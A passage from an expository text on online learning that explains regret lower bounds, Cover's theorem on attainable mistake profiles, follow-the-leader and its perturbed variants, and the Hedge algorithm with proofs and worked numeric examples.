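The formula is not a valid lower bound for two actions, because a learner can guarantee regret of about 40. The 28 in the first row is lower still because independent flips give both actions the same loss in half of the rounds, and those rounds leave the gap between them unchanged. In bit prediction exactly one guess is right in each round, which is harder for the learner. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) states that the optimal regret for three and four actions is close to $\sqrt{8T/(9\pi)}$ and $\sqrt{\pi T/8}$, or about 53 and 63 over 10,000 rounds.

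Orabona and Pal (2015), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret*, prove a lower bound that holds for finite $N$ and $T$ and has the right constant in the limit, but is much weaker before then. For a million actions and 10,000 rounds, it guarantees a regret of at least about 21, whereas the coin-flip losses cause about 243. Regret still scales as $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, and algorithms that weight actions by past performance achieve this rate.

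Because of the logarithm, extra actions add little to the regret, provided that there are enough rounds. Blum and Mansour show that regret can be large when there are too few. With 1,024 actions, for example, a random half lose 1 in the first round and the rest lose nothing. In each later round, a random half of the actions with no losses so far lose 1, as does every action that has already lost. After nine rounds, two actions still have no losses. The learner could not tell in advance which ones these would be, so its expected loss is at least 4.5. In general, when $T$ is below $\log_2 N$, this environment forces a regret of at least 1/2 per round.

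### The best sequence of actions

The learner does much worse against a benchmark that may choose a new action in every round. Blum and Mansour prove this by assigning, in each round, a loss of 0 to the action to which the learner gave the smallest probability and a loss of 1 to all the others. The smallest of $N$ probabilities is at most $1/N$, so the learner's expected loss is at least $1-1/N$ per round, while the best sequence of actions has zero loss.

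In bit prediction the gap is at least $T/2$, or 50 mistakes in 100 rounds and 5,000 in 10,000. Fair coin flips produce the same gap without an adversary. This gap stays at 0.5 per round however long the learner plays, whereas the gap to the better constant guess on coin flips falls from 0.04 per round over 100 rounds to 0.004 over 10,000.

Selection accounts for this gap too. There are $2^T$ sequences of guesses, and we can treat each of them as a policy. Putting $N=2^T$ into $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ gives about $0.59\,T$. The formula is not accurate for so many policies, but it correctly indicates growth proportional to $T$. With this many candidates, one of them is certain to fit the coin flips perfectly. (Comparators that may change action only a few times lie between the two extremes, and learners can compete with them at a higher price.)

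Roughgarden gives a reason to use fixed actions as the benchmark besides their being easier to match. If the loss vectors were independent draws from one known distribution, the optimal strategy would be to play the same action every round, the one with the smallest expected loss. A learner who nearly matches every fixed action on every sequence therefore does nearly as well as the optimal strategy for any such distribution, without knowing the distribution.

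### Which loss profiles are possible

Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem about targets also leads to an algorithm. Let $m(y)$ be the target number of mistakes on the sequence $y$, and call the targets *stable* if they meet Cover's condition that changing one bit of $y$ changes $m(y)$ by at most 1. In *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification*, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2016) prove an equality version of the theorem: for stable targets, some causal algorithm makes exactly $m(y)$ expected mistakes on every $y$ if and only if the targets average $T/2$ over all $2^T$ sequences.

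One direction is the coin-flip argument again: every algorithm averages $T/2$, so targets with any other average are impossible. For the other direction, Rakhlin and Sridharan construct the algorithm. Let $M_t(y_1,\dots,y_t)$ be the average target over all the ways in which the sequence could continue after round $t$. Then $M_0=T/2$ and $M_T=m(y)$. In round $t$, guess 1 with probability

$$q_t=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big[M_t(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},0)-M_t(y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},1)\big].$$

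Stability keeps the bracket between −1 and 1, so $q_t$ is a genuine probability. The expected loss is $1-q_t$ if the bit turns out to be 1 and $q_t$ if it turns out to be 0. Because $M_{t-1}$ is the average of the two values in the bracket, both cases simplify to

$$\tfrac12+M_t-M_{t-1}.$$

When we sum over the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving $T/2+M_T-M_0=m(y)$, which is the target. The averages treat future bits as fair coin flips only to compute $q_t$, so the result holds for every sequence.

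The theorem shows why no algorithm can match Hannan's benchmark exactly, and how close one can get. The benchmark, $\min(S,T-S)$, is stable, but for $T=100$ it averages 46.02 instead of the required 50, so no algorithm attains it. If 3.98 is added to the benchmark on every sequence, some algorithm attains the new target. That algorithm has an expected regret of 3.98 on every one of the $2^{100}$ sequences, so the coin-flip lower bound for two constant guesses is exact.

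In each round, the algorithm takes the bits so far, fills in the rounds after the current one with imaginary fair coin flips, and guesses 1 with the probability that ones come out ahead (counting a tie as half). Rakhlin and Sridharan show that the learner doesn't need to compute this probability, because drawing a single imaginary future in each round and guessing whichever bit is ahead gives the same expected number of mistakes. For $T=2$, the learner guesses at random and then repeats the first bit. It expects 0.5 mistakes on 00 and 11 and 1.5 on 01 and 10, which is half a mistake more than the benchmark in every case.

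Rakhlin and Li (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, compare this with the easy case of independent flips of a biased coin. If the coin lands on 1 with an unknown probability $p$, a learner who guesses the majority bit so far has an error rate within order $1/\sqrt T$ of $\min(p,1-p)$. Cover's theorem replaces $p$ with the observed fraction of ones and guarantees a gap of the same order on every sequence, without assuming that the bits come from a coin.

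The result has two limitations. First, stability is sufficient but not necessary. The rule "guess 0, then repeat the last bit" makes no mistakes on 00 and two on 10, so its profile is attainable but not stable. The theorem therefore covers which stable profiles are possible, but not every possible profile. Second, the algorithm has to know $T$, which is itself a fact about the future. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (Harvey, Liaw and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the learner doesn't know when play will end, the best regret guarantee that holds at every time $t$ is $\gamma\sqrt t/2$, with $\gamma\approx1.307$. After 10,000 rounds this allows a regret of about 65, compared with 40 for a learner who knows the length in advance.

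### Regret below zero

None of these lower bounds guarantees positive regret on any particular sequence. Guessing the opposite of the last bit, for example, has a regret of about −50 on 100 bits of the alternating pattern 010101…, but it is wrong on almost every bit of a sequence of zeros. Cover's theorem allows a much better compromise.

Rakhlin and Sridharan's recipe is to choose a set of sequences that deserve low loss, and to set each target to the number of bits by which $y$ differs from the nearest member of the set, plus whatever constant brings the average to $T/2$. With the all-zeros and all-ones sequences in the set, this reproduces Hannan's benchmark plus 3.98. Adding the two alternating sequences raises the constant to 5.61. Over 100 rounds, the expected mistakes are:

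| Sequence | Better constant guess | Algorithm built for constant sequences | Algorithm built for constant and alternating sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000000… | 0 | 3.98 | 5.61 |
| 010101… | 50 | 53.98 | 5.61 |

The second algorithm's regret against the constant guesses is about −44 on the alternating pattern and never more than 5.61 on any sequence. Achieving the negative regret adds at most 1.63 mistakes on other sequences. The algorithm also does well on sequences that are almost alternating, since each changed bit adds at most one mistake. Adding sequences to the set eventually stops helping, because the constant rises as the set grows. Once the set contains every sequence, the constant is $T/2$ and the algorithm can do no better than guess at random.

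*Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) gives a causal predictor that handles far more than two patterns. In the long run, it matches the lowest error rate of any finite-state predictor, meaning any rule with a fixed, finite memory. Predicting an alternating sequence requires remembering only the last bit, so the causal predictor's error rate on it tends to zero.

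People produce exploitable patterns too. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built "mind reading machines" at Bell Labs to play matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to guess the other's bit. Rakhlin and Sridharan cite accounts that one of the machines consistently predicted untrained players correctly more than half the time. If a player uses both bits about equally often, the best constant guess is right only about half the time, so a machine that did better than half against that player would have negative regret.

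Many standard algorithms cannot exploit patterns in this way. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, studied how far below zero regret can fall for several algorithms, including Hedge, which gives more probability to actions with lower past losses. If Hedge's learning rate, which controls how sharply it reacts to those losses, stays constant, its regret is never negative, as Gofer and Mansour had already proved. With the usual decreasing learning rate, regret lies between $-\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln N}$ and $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is between −42 and 83, although a learner who exploited an alternating pattern could reach nearly −5,000. Hedge uses only the total loss of each action, and on an alternating sequence the two totals never differ by more than one. It can exploit the pattern only if someone adds a policy such as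 "the opposite of the last bit" to the list from which it chooses.

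## Following the past leader, and why noise is needed

In each round, a causal learner can play the policy that has done best so far, since it can't know which will be best over all $T$ rounds. This policy is the *leader*, and always playing it is called *follow-the-leader*. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. In machine learning, it amounts to retraining a predictor on all past data before every round.

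On the ten bits 1101110110, "always 1" leads after every bit. Because the leader never changes, a learner that follows it plays the best constant guess from the second round onwards, and its regret is at most 1.

### A learner one round ahead

Write $b_t$ for the leader after $t$ rounds, meaning the action with the smallest total loss over rounds 1 to $t$. Follow-the-leader plays $b_{t-1}$ in round $t$ (and anything at all in round 1). Compare it with an imaginary learner that plays $b_t$ in round $t$, so that its choice already takes the current round's losses into account. No causal algorithm can do this. The *be-the-leader lemma*, which Orabona credits to Hannan, says that the imaginary learner's regret is never positive:

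$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(b_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(b_T).$$

The proof is by induction on $T$. For $T=1$ the two sides are the same. Now suppose that the lemma holds for $T-1$ rounds. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ell_t(b_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ell_t(b_{T-1})\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\ell_t(b_T).$$

The first inequality is the lemma for $T-1$ rounds. The second holds because $b_{T-1}$ has the smallest total loss over those rounds. Adding $\ell_T(b_T)$ to both ends gives the lemma for $T$ rounds.

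Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows this without induction by tracking the smallest total loss from round to round. In round $t$ the new leader $b_t$ adds $\ell_t(b_t)$ to its past total, which was no smaller than the old leader's. The smallest total therefore rises by at least $\ell_t(b_t)$, which is the imaginary learner's loss in that round. Summed over all rounds, the imaginary learner's losses cannot exceed the final smallest total.

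The lemma turns directly into a bound for the real learner. Since the imaginary learner loses no more than the best fixed action, the regret of follow-the-leader satisfies

$$R_T\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\ell_t(b_{t-1})-\ell_t(b_t)\big].$$

Each bracket is the extra loss from being one round late. If the leader barely changes from one round to the next, a property called *stability*, the brackets are small and so is the regret. The argument requires only stability, so the future need not resemble the past.

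### Guessing numbers

Orabona's number-guessing game shows how well this can work. In each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, the adversary reveals a number $y_t$ in the same range, and the learner pays the squared difference. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of the numbers, so follow-the-leader guesses the average so far. One new number changes that average by

$$b_t-b_{t-1}=\frac{y_t-b_{t-1}}{t},$$

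which is at most $1/t$ in size. Moving a guess by some amount changes its squared loss by at most twice that amount, so being one round late costs at most $2/t$. Orabona uses a slightly looser estimate, $4/t$. Since $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1T\le 1+\ln T$, the regret is at most

$$4+4\ln T.$$

For 10,000 rounds this is about 41, or 0.004 per round. The learner does not randomise, and the guarantee holds even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. Deterministic learners fail in bit prediction because they must guess exactly 0 or 1, but here the learner can also guess anything in between. If the numbers alternate between 0 and 1, the running average settles near 0.5 and the learner loses about 0.25 per round, as does the best fixed guess.

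The leader's stability also depends on the squared loss. Suppose the loss for a guess of $x$ is instead the absolute difference $|x-y_t|$. The best fixed guess is then a median of the numbers, which for a sequence of bits is whichever bit is more common. When the counts of zeros and ones are nearly equal, two more bits can move the median from 0 to 1, however long the game has lasted. The leader is therefore unstable, even though the guesses can still take any value between 0 and 1.

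### A leader that keeps changing

The standard example of failure has two actions. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, use it, as do the lecture slides of Mohri, in *Advanced Machine Learning*. With the actions labelled in a convenient order, the losses are $(0.5,0)$ in the first round and then alternate between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$:

| Round | Losses | Totals before the round | Follow-the-leader pays | One round ahead pays |
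|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 or 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (1.5, 2) | 1 | 0 |

From the second round on, the leading action, ahead by half a point, loses 1 and falls half a point behind. Over 100 rounds, follow-the-leader loses at least 99, while the two fixed actions lose 49.5 and 50. The learner that sees one round ahead loses nothing, so the one-round delay adds a loss of 1 in every round after the first.

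Kalai and Vempala quantify the connection with stability by showing that follow-the-leader's total loss is at most the final leader's total loss plus the number of times the leader changed. In a round where the leader stays the same, the learner's loss equals the rise in the smallest total loss. If the leader changes, the learner's loss exceeds that rise by at most 1. When the losses are independent draws from one distribution and one action is clearly better, the leader soon stops changing. Hartline notes that follow-the-leader is optimal for independent draws.

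The leader can change often even without a hostile opponent. Kalai and Vempala point out that adaptive Huffman coding, a compression method that rebuilds its code from the symbol counts so far, is a follow-the-leader algorithm, and the data being compressed could plausibly alternate between symbols.

### Hannan's noise

Every deterministic rule fails on some sequence, so the learner has to randomize. Hannan's strategy still follows the leader, but it adds random noise to the past totals before choosing one. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi describe it as a smoothed version of the best response to the opponent's past moves.

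Before each guess in bit prediction, the learner adds a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and some width $w$ to each action's total number of mistakes, then plays the action with the smaller sum. If one action is ahead by more than $w$ mistakes, the noise makes no difference. If the two are nearly level, the choice is close to a coin flip, which is what the learner needs on the alternating sequence.

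The noise does some harm, because it sometimes makes the worse action look better. Kalai and Vempala found a much shorter way than Hannan's to weigh this harm against the benefit. For any fixed sequence of bits, the expected loss in each round is the same whether the learner draws its noise once at the start or afresh every round, so suppose that it draws once.

We first treat the noise as the losses of an extra round 0. By the be-the-leader lemma, a learner that sees one round ahead does at least as well over rounds 0 to $T$ as any fixed action. Its loss over rounds 1 to $T$ is therefore at most the best action's total loss plus the noise on that action, which averages $w/2$.

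Second, compare the real learner with the one a round ahead. If the new bit is 1, the total for "guess 0" rises by 1 and the other total stays where it is. The blurred total for "guess 0" was uniform on an interval of length $w$, and is now uniform on the same interval moved up by 1. The old and new intervals overlap except for a fraction $1/w$. On the overlap the two learners behave identically, so being one round late costs at most $1/w$ in expectation. Adding both costs over $T$ rounds gives

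$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\;\le\;\frac{w}{2}+\frac{T}{w}.$$

Over 10,000 rounds, a noise width of 10 limits regret to at most 1,005, nearly all of it from changes of leader. A width of 2,000 gives the same limit, but mostly because the learner ignores real differences between the actions. The best width is $\sqrt{2T}$, about 141, and regret is then at most that same number. The optimal regret for this problem is about 40, so this simple method is within a factor of four of it.

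A learner who does not know $T$ can let the noise grow with the square root of the round number, as Hannan did. Each increase in the noise counts as another small pretend loss. With a width of $2\sqrt t$ in round $t$, the noise adds at most $\sqrt T$ to the regret in total. Being one round late adds at most $1/(2\sqrt t)$ in round $t$, which also sums to at most $\sqrt T$. The regret is therefore at most $2\sqrt T$, or 200 after 10,000 rounds.

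Hannan's own numbers are a little different. As Chen restates them for an opponent with $m$ possible moves, he added uniform noise of width $\sqrt{6(t-1)/m}$ to the count of each past move. (In bit prediction this is the same as adding noise to the mistakes, because every 1 so far is a mistake for "guess 0".) If no two actions ever differ by more than 1 in a single round, the expected regret lies between

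$$-\sqrt{1.5\,mT}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{6\,mT}.$$

For predicting bits over 10,000 rounds, the bounds on regret are −173 and 346. The lower bound means that Hannan's strategy, which like Hedge uses only totals, cannot gain much from an alternating pattern.

### Noise for many actions

Uniform noise scales badly with the number of actions. If all $N$ totals can rise in the same round, the extra loss from being late becomes $N/w$, and the same calculation gives a regret of up to $\sqrt{2NT}$. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 4,470, nearly half the number of rounds. Kalai and Vempala fixed this by drawing the noise from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail.

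Hartline presents their argument with coins. For each action, the learner flips a coin that lands on heads with a small probability $\epsilon$ until the first heads. The number of tails is the action's bonus. The learner subtracts each action's bonus from that action's past total and plays the action with the lowest result.

We can bound how often one round changes the leader by flipping the coins in a convenient order. At each step, we flip the coin of the remaining action that is in last place. Tails improves its score by 1, and heads fixes its score and removes it from the process. When only one action remains, it is at least level with all the others. Its next flip is tails with probability $1-\epsilon$, which puts it at least one point ahead. A single round can't overturn that lead, since losses lie between 0 and 1. So the leader stays the same with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,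 whatever the losses are, and using the leader from before the round instead of the one after it adds at most $\epsilon$ to the expected loss per round.

The cost of the noise is at most the largest of the $N$ bonuses. If all the actions flip together, each set of flips eliminates about a fraction $\epsilon$ of those remaining. It takes about $(\ln N)/\epsilon$ flips to get down to one action, and that action lasts another $1/\epsilon$ flips on average. The expected regret is thus at most

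$$\epsilon T+\frac{1+\ln N}{\epsilon},$$

which is $2\sqrt{T(1+\ln N)}$ for the best choice of $\epsilon$. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds this is about 562 instead of 4,470. The order of growth, $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, is the best possible. Hedge, also known as exponential weights, is itself equivalent to following a perturbed leader with noise of another shape.

These guarantees hold for a sequence fixed in advance. An adversary that reacts to the learner's actions could gradually work out a single draw of noise and exploit it. Kalai and Vempala, and also Hartline, therefore have the learner draw fresh noise every round against such an adversary. The learner's action probabilities then depend only on past losses, and the same bound holds.

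### One optimisation per round

For a short list of actions, following a perturbed leader has little advantage over other methods. It is useful in practice when the actions are too numerous to list but are all built from the same small set of parts.

A commuter who crosses a street grid 20 blocks wide and 20 blocks long, always heading towards the destination, can choose from about 138 billion routes, but the grid has only 840 street segments. The time a route takes is the sum of the times on its 40 segments. Keeping a separate weight for every route is impractical without a shortcut for the calculation. Following the perturbed leader doesn't need one. Each morning the learner adds a separate random number to each segment's total past time, then runs an ordinary shortest-path program, unchanged, to find the best fixed route for the resulting totals.

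Kalai and Vempala prove a bound for every problem of this kind. Represent each decision as a list of numbers $d$ and each round's costs as another list $s$ of the same length, so that the loss is $d\cdot s$, the sum of the products. For a route, $d$ has a 1 for each segment on it and a 0 for every other segment. With uniform noise of a suitable width, the expected regret is at most

$$2\sqrt{DRAT}.$$

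Here $D$ is the largest total difference between two decisions, $R$ is the largest loss in one round, and $A$ is the largest sum of the absolute costs in $s$. The proof is the same as for bits, but with overlapping cubes instead of overlapping intervals.

The bound can be weak. On the street grid, if each segment takes between 0 and 1 minute, then $D=80$, $R=40$ and $A=840$. Over 10,000 trips, the bound allows a regret of 33 minutes per trip, though no trip takes more than 40. It falls to about 3 minutes only after a million trips. Adding separate noise to each of the 138 billion routes would guarantee a regret of at most about 4 minutes per trip over 10,000 trips, but no one could run that method. Kalai and Vempala accept that methods designed for one problem may have better bounds than theirs. Their approach is a general conversion that lets anyone who can solve the problem with all the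 data in hand also handle it round by round.

Even one optimisation per round can take too much computation. A database that keeps its items in a search tree could compute the best tree for the perturbed counts before every lookup, which Kalai and Vempala call an "absurd extreme". Their lazy version rounds each item's count up to a random threshold and rebuilds the tree only when a real count reaches its threshold. With 100 items and a million lookups, it rebuilds the tree about 10,000 times and has a regret of at most 2 comparisons per lookup. This version saves work by reusing the noise, so it is safe only if the lookups do not depend on the tree's random choices.

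### When the optimiser is not enough

The argument depends on an optimiser that finds the exact leader. *Paper 1 Quiz* (2008), a course quiz on Kalai and Vempala's method, shows what can happen when the optimiser is only guaranteed to come within a factor of 2. Suppose there are nine actions and 100 rounds. Every action loses 1 in each of the first ten rounds. After that, each action in turn loses 1 per round for ten rounds while the others lose nothing. From the tenth round on, every action's total is between 10 and 20, so any choice is within a factor of 2 of the leader. The optimiser could therefore always return the action that is about to lose. The learner would lose 100, while every fixed action would lose only 20. Kalai and Vempala show that the method still works if the approximation error is tiny compared with $1/T$, or if the approximate solution is close to the exact one in every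 component.

An exact optimiser is not always enough either. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied $N$ policies with no structure in common, assuming that the learner can find the best policy on any past data in a single step. Even so, every algorithm needs a total computing time of order $\sqrt N$ to guarantee a regret below 1/2 per round, and they give an algorithm that essentially achieves this. Without the optimiser, the time is of order $N$. For $2^{40}$ policies, the optimiser reduces the work from about a trillion steps to about a million, but learning from independent draws with the same optimiser takes time of order $\log N$, which is a few dozen steps.

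The street grid avoids this limit because noise on its 840 segments perturbs all 138 billion routes. Unrelated policies share no segments, and just drawing separate noise for each of them takes $N$ steps.

When policies respond to an observation, such as a barometer reading, the learner can instead add noise to the record of past days. It attaches a random number to each day, as if the loss from predicting rain on that day had been slightly higher or lower, and asks the optimiser for the best policy on the altered record. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, prove that this method has regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}\,(\ln T)^2$ with one call to the optimiser per round. The proof requires the observations to be independent draws from one unknown distribution, but an adversary may choose the losses after seeing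 each observation. The result settled a question open since 2012, though the factor $(\ln T)^2$ is about 85 for 10,000 rounds, so the guarantee is of little use until $T$ is very large.

The proof also shows why the observations need some regularity. The learner risks added regret only when policies close to the lead disagree about the current observation. The noise makes such disagreements rare on past days, and if new days come from the same distribution, they are rare on new days too. An adversary who chooses the observations freely could pick one that causes disagreement every time.

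In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) allow the distribution to change from day to day, even in response to the learner. They require only that no observation becomes more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. Their learner uses Gaussian noise of a constant size on each past observation and does not need to know the fixed distribution, $\sigma$ or $T$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order $d\sqrt{T/\sigma}$, where $d$ measures the richness of the comparison class.

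As $\sigma$ falls towards zero, the adversary's choices become less restricted and the computational obstacle returns. With unlimited computing time, a learner can still keep its regret growing only with the square root of $\ln(1/\sigma)$. But *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) proves that if a learner relies on the optimiser and plays only policies from the comparison class, its total running time must grow faster than $\sqrt{d/\sigma}$ to reach that rate. This time is exponentially large when $\sigma$ is exponentially small.

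## Weighting actions by past performance: two complete proofs

A learner can calculate its probabilities directly from how well each action has done, instead of adding noise to the totals and following the leader. This leads to two more proofs that regret per round can tend to zero, one based on the logarithm of a total weight and the other on the length of a vector.

### When one action never loses

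Roth begins with an easy case in which one of the $N$ actions has zero loss in every round, but the learner does not know which. In each round, the learner spreads its probability evenly over the $W_t$ actions that have not yet lost anything. Any of these that loses something in this round is then removed, so the expected loss is at most the fraction removed, $1-W_{t+1}/W_t$. Because $1-x\le-\ln x$, this is at most $\ln W_t-\ln W_{t+1}$. Summed over the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and leave at most $\ln N$, since the perfect action is never removed. With 1,024 actions, the learner's total expected loss is at most about 6.9, however long it plays.

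If every action sometimes loses, the list eventually empties. The learner could instead choose at random among the actions tied for the smallest total loss so far. For losses of 0 or 1, Blum and Mansour prove that its expected loss is then at most $(1+\ln N)L^*+\ln N$, where $L^*$ is the best action's total loss. With ten actions and $L^*=100$, the bound is about 333. They note that this learner loses most when few actions are tied, because each then has a large share of the probability. It would do better to keep some probability on actions with slightly larger total losses.

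### Exponential weights

*Hedge* does this by shrinking an action's weight after each loss without ever setting it to zero. Let $L_t(i)$ be the total loss of action $i$ over rounds 1 to $t$. Before round $t$, the action has the weight

$$w_t(i)=e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)},$$

and the learner plays it with probability $p_t(i)=w_t(i)/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of all the weights. The number $\eta>0$ is the *learning rate*. After the round, the learner multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) credits the algorithm to Vovk (1990), Littlestone and Warmuth (1994), and Freund and Schapire (1997).

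With $\eta=\ln 2\approx0.69$, a loss of 1 halves an action's weight, so we can work through three rounds with three actions by hand:

| Round | Weights | Total weight | Probabilities | Losses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
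| After | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | | | |

The learner's expected loss is 1.82 and the first action's loss is 1, so the regret is 0.82. In each round the total weight falls by a fraction equal to half the expected loss. These fractions are a third, three eighths and a fifth. Large expected losses therefore shrink the total weight quickly. But the total cannot fall below the weight of the best action, which limits how much the learner can lose.

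To turn this into a proof, we bound $\ln W_{T+1}$ from below and above. The lower bound comes from keeping only the best action's weight:

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\ge\;-\eta L^*.$$

For the upper bound, one round multiplies the total weight by $\sum_i p_t(i)e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. We need the inequality

$$\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}\;\le\;-\eta\,\ell_t(p_t)+\frac{\eta^2}{8},$$

which is due to Wassily Hoeffding. Treat the left side as a function $\psi(\eta)$. At zero, its value is 0 and its slope is $-\ell_t(p_t)$. Its second derivative at any point $s$ is the variance of the loss when the action's probabilities are proportional to $p_t(i)e^{-s\ell_t(i)}$. Losses between 0 and 1 are never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so this variance is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem then gives the inequality.

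The total weight starts at $N$, so adding up the rounds gives

$$\ln W_{T+1}\;\le\;\ln N-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(p_t)+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}.$$

Comparing this with the lower bound and dividing by $\eta$ bounds the expected regret:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(p_t)-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is large if the learner reacts too slowly to differences between the actions, and the second if it reacts too strongly to each new loss. They are equal at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which gives the bound in Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi:

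$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the tuned learning rate is about 0.136. Each of the two terms in the regret bound is about 17, so regret is at most 34, or 0.034 per round. At this rate, an action five losses behind the leader has about half the leader's probability, and one 34 behind has about 1 per cent of it.

The noise that makes a perturbed leader equivalent to Hedge has a simple form. Suppose each action has an alarm that goes off after a random time $X_i/w_t(i)$, where $X_i$ is a standard exponential variable. The chance that a particular alarm goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is exactly $p_t(i)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ doesn't change which alarm is first, so the learner could equally well play the action with the smallest value of

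$$L_{t-1}(i)+\frac{\ln X_i}{\eta}.$$

This is the past total plus noise. The variable $-\ln X_i$ has a Gumbel distribution, so Hedge is exactly the same as subtracting Gumbel noise, scaled by $1/\eta$, from the totals and playing the leader.

### Choosing the learning rate

Small errors in the rate increase the bound only moderately. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound rises from 34 to 42 if the rate is twice or half the tuned value, and to 171 if the rate is ten times too high or too low.

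Orabona and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* give bounds equivalent to $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$, or 68 in this example, with a learning rate of $\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. Hoeffding's inequality shows that Hedge has regret of at most 42 at this rate, which is half the one above. Most of the difference between 68 and 34 therefore comes from the analysis rather than the learning rate.

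A different rate is better when some action has very little loss. For losses of 0 or 1, Blum and Mansour study a variant that multiplies a losing action's weight by $1-\eta$. Its regret is at most $\ln N/\eta+\eta L^*$. A learner who knew $L^*$ could choose $\eta$ to guarantee regret of at most $2\sqrt{L^*\ln N}$, provided that this $\eta$ is no more than 1/2. This bound is smaller than $\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$ whenever the best action loses in fewer than an eighth of the rounds. If the best of ten actions loses only 10 times in 1,000 rounds, for example, the bound is 9.6.

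A curved loss can allow an even smaller regret bound. Suppose $N$ forecasters each predict a number between 0 and 1, and the learner predicts their weighted average, with squared error as the loss. For $\eta\le1/2$ and outcome $y$ between 0 and 1, the function $e^{-\eta(x-y)^2}$ is concave in the forecast $x$ on $[0,1]$, so its value at the average forecast is at least the average of its values at the individual forecasts. The inequality for one round then holds without the term $\eta^2/8$. With $\eta=1/2$, regret is at most $2\ln N$, or about 4.6 for ten forecasters, however many rounds there are. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a more complicated way of combining the forecasts reduces this bound to $\tfrac12\ln N$. A learner guessing whole bits can't benefit in this way, because its expected loss is linear in its probabilities.

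### When the number of rounds is unknown

The tuned rate depends on $T$. A learner who doesn't know $T$ can guess a small value, run Hedge for that many rounds, then double the guess and start again. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a bound for this *doubling trick* that is about 3.41 times the bound for known $T$, or 116 in the running example. The bound is larger partly because each restart discards everything the learner has learned.

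Letting the rate fall gradually is better. In round $t$, the learner uses the rate $\eta_t$ with all the past totals, so $w_t(i)=e^{-\eta_tL_{t-1}(i)}$. Total weights calculated at different rates aren't comparable, but the proof still works if we replace the logarithm of the total weight with

$$A_t(\eta)=-\frac1\eta\,\ln\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\eta L_t(i)}\right).$$

This is a kind of average of the actions' total losses that favours the smaller ones. It is at most $\ln N/\eta$ above the smallest total. Lowering $\eta$ weakens the preference for small totals, so it can only raise $A_t$. In this notation, Hoeffding's inequality becomes

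$$\ell_t(p_t)\;\le\;A_t(\eta_t)-A_{t-1}(\eta_t)+\frac{\eta_t}{8}.$$

Because the rates never rise, $A_{t-1}(\eta_t)$ is at least $A_{t-1}(\eta_{t-1})$. Making this replacement and summing lets the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves a regret of at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta_T}+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, each part is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ after any number of rounds $T$, which is 48 in the running example. Harvey and colleagues note that no better guarantee is possible for Hedge with rates of the form $c/\sqrt t$.

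Not knowing $T$ thus raises the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) still described it as an open problem whether another algorithm could avoid this increase for general $N$.

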